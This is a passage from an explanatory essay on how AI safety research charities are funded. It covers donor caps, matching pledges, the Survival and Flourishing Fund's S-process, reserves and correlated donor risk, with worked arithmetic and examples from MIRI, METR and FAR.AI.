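Disclosing funding does not save anyone's job or stop a researcher from wanting to please a funder. It can also help a charity's opponents, who may attack its donors instead of answering its arguments. A policy group might reasonably worry about such attacks, but a group that mainly produces independent assessments has a much weaker excuse for keeping its funding secret.

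### Caps and matching grants

A charity can refuse to let any one donor supply more than a set share of its income. The largest grant it can then accept is:

largest grant = money from everyone else × cap ÷ (1 − cap)

Suppose a charity's main funder can provide at most 50 per cent of its funding. If smaller donors have given $2 million, the main funder can give up to $2 million. If another donor adds $500,000, the main funder can add $500,000 too, so each outside dollar can bring in another. Coefficient Giving describes these as implicit matches and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

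The same arithmetic applies when a small donor leaves. If the charity loses $500,000 of outside money, it must also give up $500,000 from its main funder, so its income falls by $1 million. A charity that enforced the cap strictly every year might therefore have to lay off staff its main funder was willing to pay for.

If every charity adopted a cap, the whole field could lose money. The next table applies a cap to the earlier totals for AI safety, to which Coefficient Giving contributed $409 million in 2025 and expects to contribute $1 billion in 2026. It assumes that the other funders' money is distributed so that Coefficient Giving can give as much as possible under the cap.

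| Cap on Coefficient Giving's share | Unlocked by each outside dollar | Most the field could receive, 2025 | Most the field could receive, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | $0.50 | $236 million | $1,278 million |
| One-half | $1 | $314 million | $1,704 million |
| Two-thirds | $2 | $471 million | $1,852 million |
| No cap | – | $566 million | $1,852 million |

A universal 50 per cent cap would have cost the field at least 45 per cent of its money in 2025, but might cost only 8 per cent in 2026. The field could hardly afford caps when it had almost no alternative funders, but they cost less as other funders grow.

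Funders can reward charities for finding other donors. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, which pay a set amount, such as 50 cents or $3, for each dollar a charity raises elsewhere, up to a limit. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended that year, including $719,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000. Applicants who accepted a pledge received a higher evaluation because the calculation included the outside money. A charity that cannot raise that money loses the pledge, so the scheme favours groups that are good at fundraising. The fund continued the scheme in 2026, with rates such as 2-to-1.

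The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a matching pledge in its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people, more than half of them new donors, gave $1.8 million, which secured $1.6 million from the fund. Some 71 per cent of the donors' money arrived on or after 25 December, when many people gave to help reach the full match. Charities often receive a lot in the last days of the tax year, so the match may not explain all of this late giving.

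MIRI was still well short of its $6 million goal when an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz supplied about 61 per cent of the $16.3 million total, and the 350 donors supplied 11 per cent. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled, and it no longer had to spend much of 2026 raising money. One very large gift made its jobs more secure, and a strict cap would have forced MIRI to refuse a gift of that kind.

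### Reserves, longer grants and exit grants

Reserves give a charity time to find another funder. METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million after spending $8.2 million that year, according to ProPublica, so it could have continued for about eight months without new income. A director whose charity has a year's wages in the bank can also publish something the main donor will hate. But money held in reserve isn't funding research, and donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years may object to leaving it unspent.

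Longer grants protect a charity best when they end at different times. If a charity has three equal grants that all expire in December, it could lose all its grant income at once. If one grant expires each year, the charity can lose only a third of that income in any year and has time to adjust. The drawback is that the funder cannot easily move its money if a project does poorly or a better one appears.

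A promised exit grant gives staff time to look for other work when a funder leaves, though their research might still end if nobody else wants to fund it. Suppose a foundation gives $100 million a year and ends a tenth of its grants, by value, each year. Giving those grantees one more year at the same level would cost $10 million annually.

### Letting more people choose

Regranting changes who picks the projects, but the money still comes from the same source. A researcher whose idea doesn't interest one regrantor can try another, so regranting reduces the influence of a single grantmaker's taste. It offers little protection if the donor behind all the regrantors loses money. Regrantors who work quickly and know the applicants personally may also check them less carefully.

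The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides up the decisions more formally, through its S-process (short for "simulation process"). Charities apply, and the funder chooses several recommenders. For each application they study, the recommenders estimate how valuable the first dollar would be and how much the charity could receive before another dollar would do no good. They can also adjust how quickly the value falls between those two points. After that, they read each other's notes, discuss the applications and revise their numbers.

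The funder rates the recommenders in the same way, setting how much it values letting each one allocate the first dollar and how fast that value falls as that recommender allocates more. A computer then distributes the money in small amounts, for example $1,000 at a time. Each amount goes to the recommender the funder values most at that point, then to the charity that recommender values most. The computer updates the values and repeats this until the money runs out. In 2025 the funder could also adjust the final amounts.

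If the value of money to a charity falls in a straight line, then:

value of next dollar = value of first dollar × (1 − money received ÷ most it can use)

Suppose a recommender values the first dollar given to charity A at 10 and the first dollar given to charity B at 6, and thinks A can use $200,000. The recommender's first $80,000 goes to A, by which point the value of A's next dollar has fallen to 6. After that, the money goes to both. If somebody else has already given A $80,000, the recommender can start funding B immediately.

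In the S-process, an application can succeed because one recommender strongly favours it. If three recommenders' scores were averaged, a charity rated 9, 0 and 0 would lose to one rated 4, 4 and 4, but in the S-process the recommender who gave the 9 can fund the first charity. In 2025 the fund also added a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views. This simulated recommender gave nothing to MIRI, which received $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the three recommenders in one specialised group. FAR.AI got most of its money from the simulated recommender. The process can therefore support both unusual and widely liked work, but it also gives a harmful project more chances of being funded, because only one recommender has to favour it.

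It is also slow. Applications for 2026 closed between April and July, and the fund planned to announce results between September and November. Faster "speculation grants" help applicants who cannot wait, and the fund had paid out $6.15 million of its 2025 recommendations that way before the round finished. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists extra recommendations for other donors to consider. Tallinn provided all the money in the 2025 round itself, so having twelve recommenders gave applicants a wider range of opinion but did not protect them if he lost interest.

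### Other ways to earn a salary

Researchers who dislike depending on donors can look for another employer, but every source of pay brings some pressure.

| Who pays | What could end the job | Conclusions that could be unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Donors worried about AI | A donor changes priorities or loses money | The danger is small |
| AI company | The company cuts its safety team | Its new model is unsafe to release |
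| Government | An election or budget cut | Current policy is wrong |
| University | A grant or fixed-term contract runs out | Depends on who funds the grant |
| Paying clients | Clients choose another evaluator | The client's product failed |

Safety staff at AI companies see things that outsiders cannot, but many own shares that would fall in value if they found a serious problem. Some critics think nobody who judges whether a model is safe should hold shares in its developer. But if losing their shares left safety staff paid less than their colleagues, good researchers could be pushed towards making AI more capable instead. A company could avoid this by replacing the shares with cash of similar value, though employees who expect the share price to rise would still feel they had lost out.

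Tenured professors can keep their salaries after publishing almost any honest conclusion, but few other researchers have that security. Many doctoral students and junior staff, for example, rely on grants. Government researchers do not need to please donors, but a new minister may close their programme for reasons unrelated to their work.

A charity can combine government contracts, private donations and fees from a few clients. It will probably displease one of these funders eventually, but is less likely to displease all of them at once. METR, for example, earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office, which has no product to sell and no stake in METR's donors.

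### Many donors with the same shares

A charity with 1,000 donors who all work at Anthropic is protected against a quarrel with any one of them, but not against a fall in the company's share price. The next table shows what would happen to a charity that receives $10 million a year if its donors cut their gifts in proportion to the value of their shares.

| Who gives the $10 million | Only Anthropic's shares halve | All AI shares halve |
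|---|---|---|
| One Anthropic founder | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1,000 Anthropic employees | $5 million | $5 million |
| 500 Anthropic and 500 OpenAI employees | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| 250 Anthropic employees and 750 people with no AI shares | $8.75 million | $8.75 million |

Real donors would not move in perfect step, because some sell their shares early or have savings elsewhere. Statisticians measure how closely two amounts move together by their correlation, from 0 for unrelated amounts to 1 for amounts that always rise and fall together. If all donors give equal amounts that vary equally, the number of unrelated donors who would provide the same stability is:

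equivalent donors = number of donors ÷ (1 + (number of donors − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between donors' giving is 0.5, 1,000 donors provide about as much stability as two unrelated ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about ten. Recruiting another thousand donors from the same company would barely change either number.

In boom years, MIRI received substantial support from people with money in cryptocurrency, and it thought the fall in those markets in late 2025 might have reduced donations to its fundraiser. Donors can reduce the risk from falling prices by selling shares before they promise the money, and a charity can immediately sell any shares it receives. Both would miss out on further gains if the price kept rising.

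A crash in AI shares could also reduce a charity's income just as AI companies, the most obvious alternative employers for its researchers, were cutting jobs. Savings would help most if researchers kept them in something other than AI shares.

### What individuals can do

Researchers can make it easier to leave by keeping up skills that other employers want, such as commercial engineering. This leaves them less time for obscure questions that only a charity would fund.

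Researchers can also ask for written terms before they accept a grant or contract. The terms could give the funder a fixed period to comment on a draft and remove confidential details, but no right to approve the conclusions. They could also set out who keeps the data and code if the money stops. A large institute can probably insist on such terms more easily than someone who needs the money for next month's rent. Even METR had only an informal understanding about what OpenAI's reviewers would check, although OpenAI had a legally binding right to block publication.
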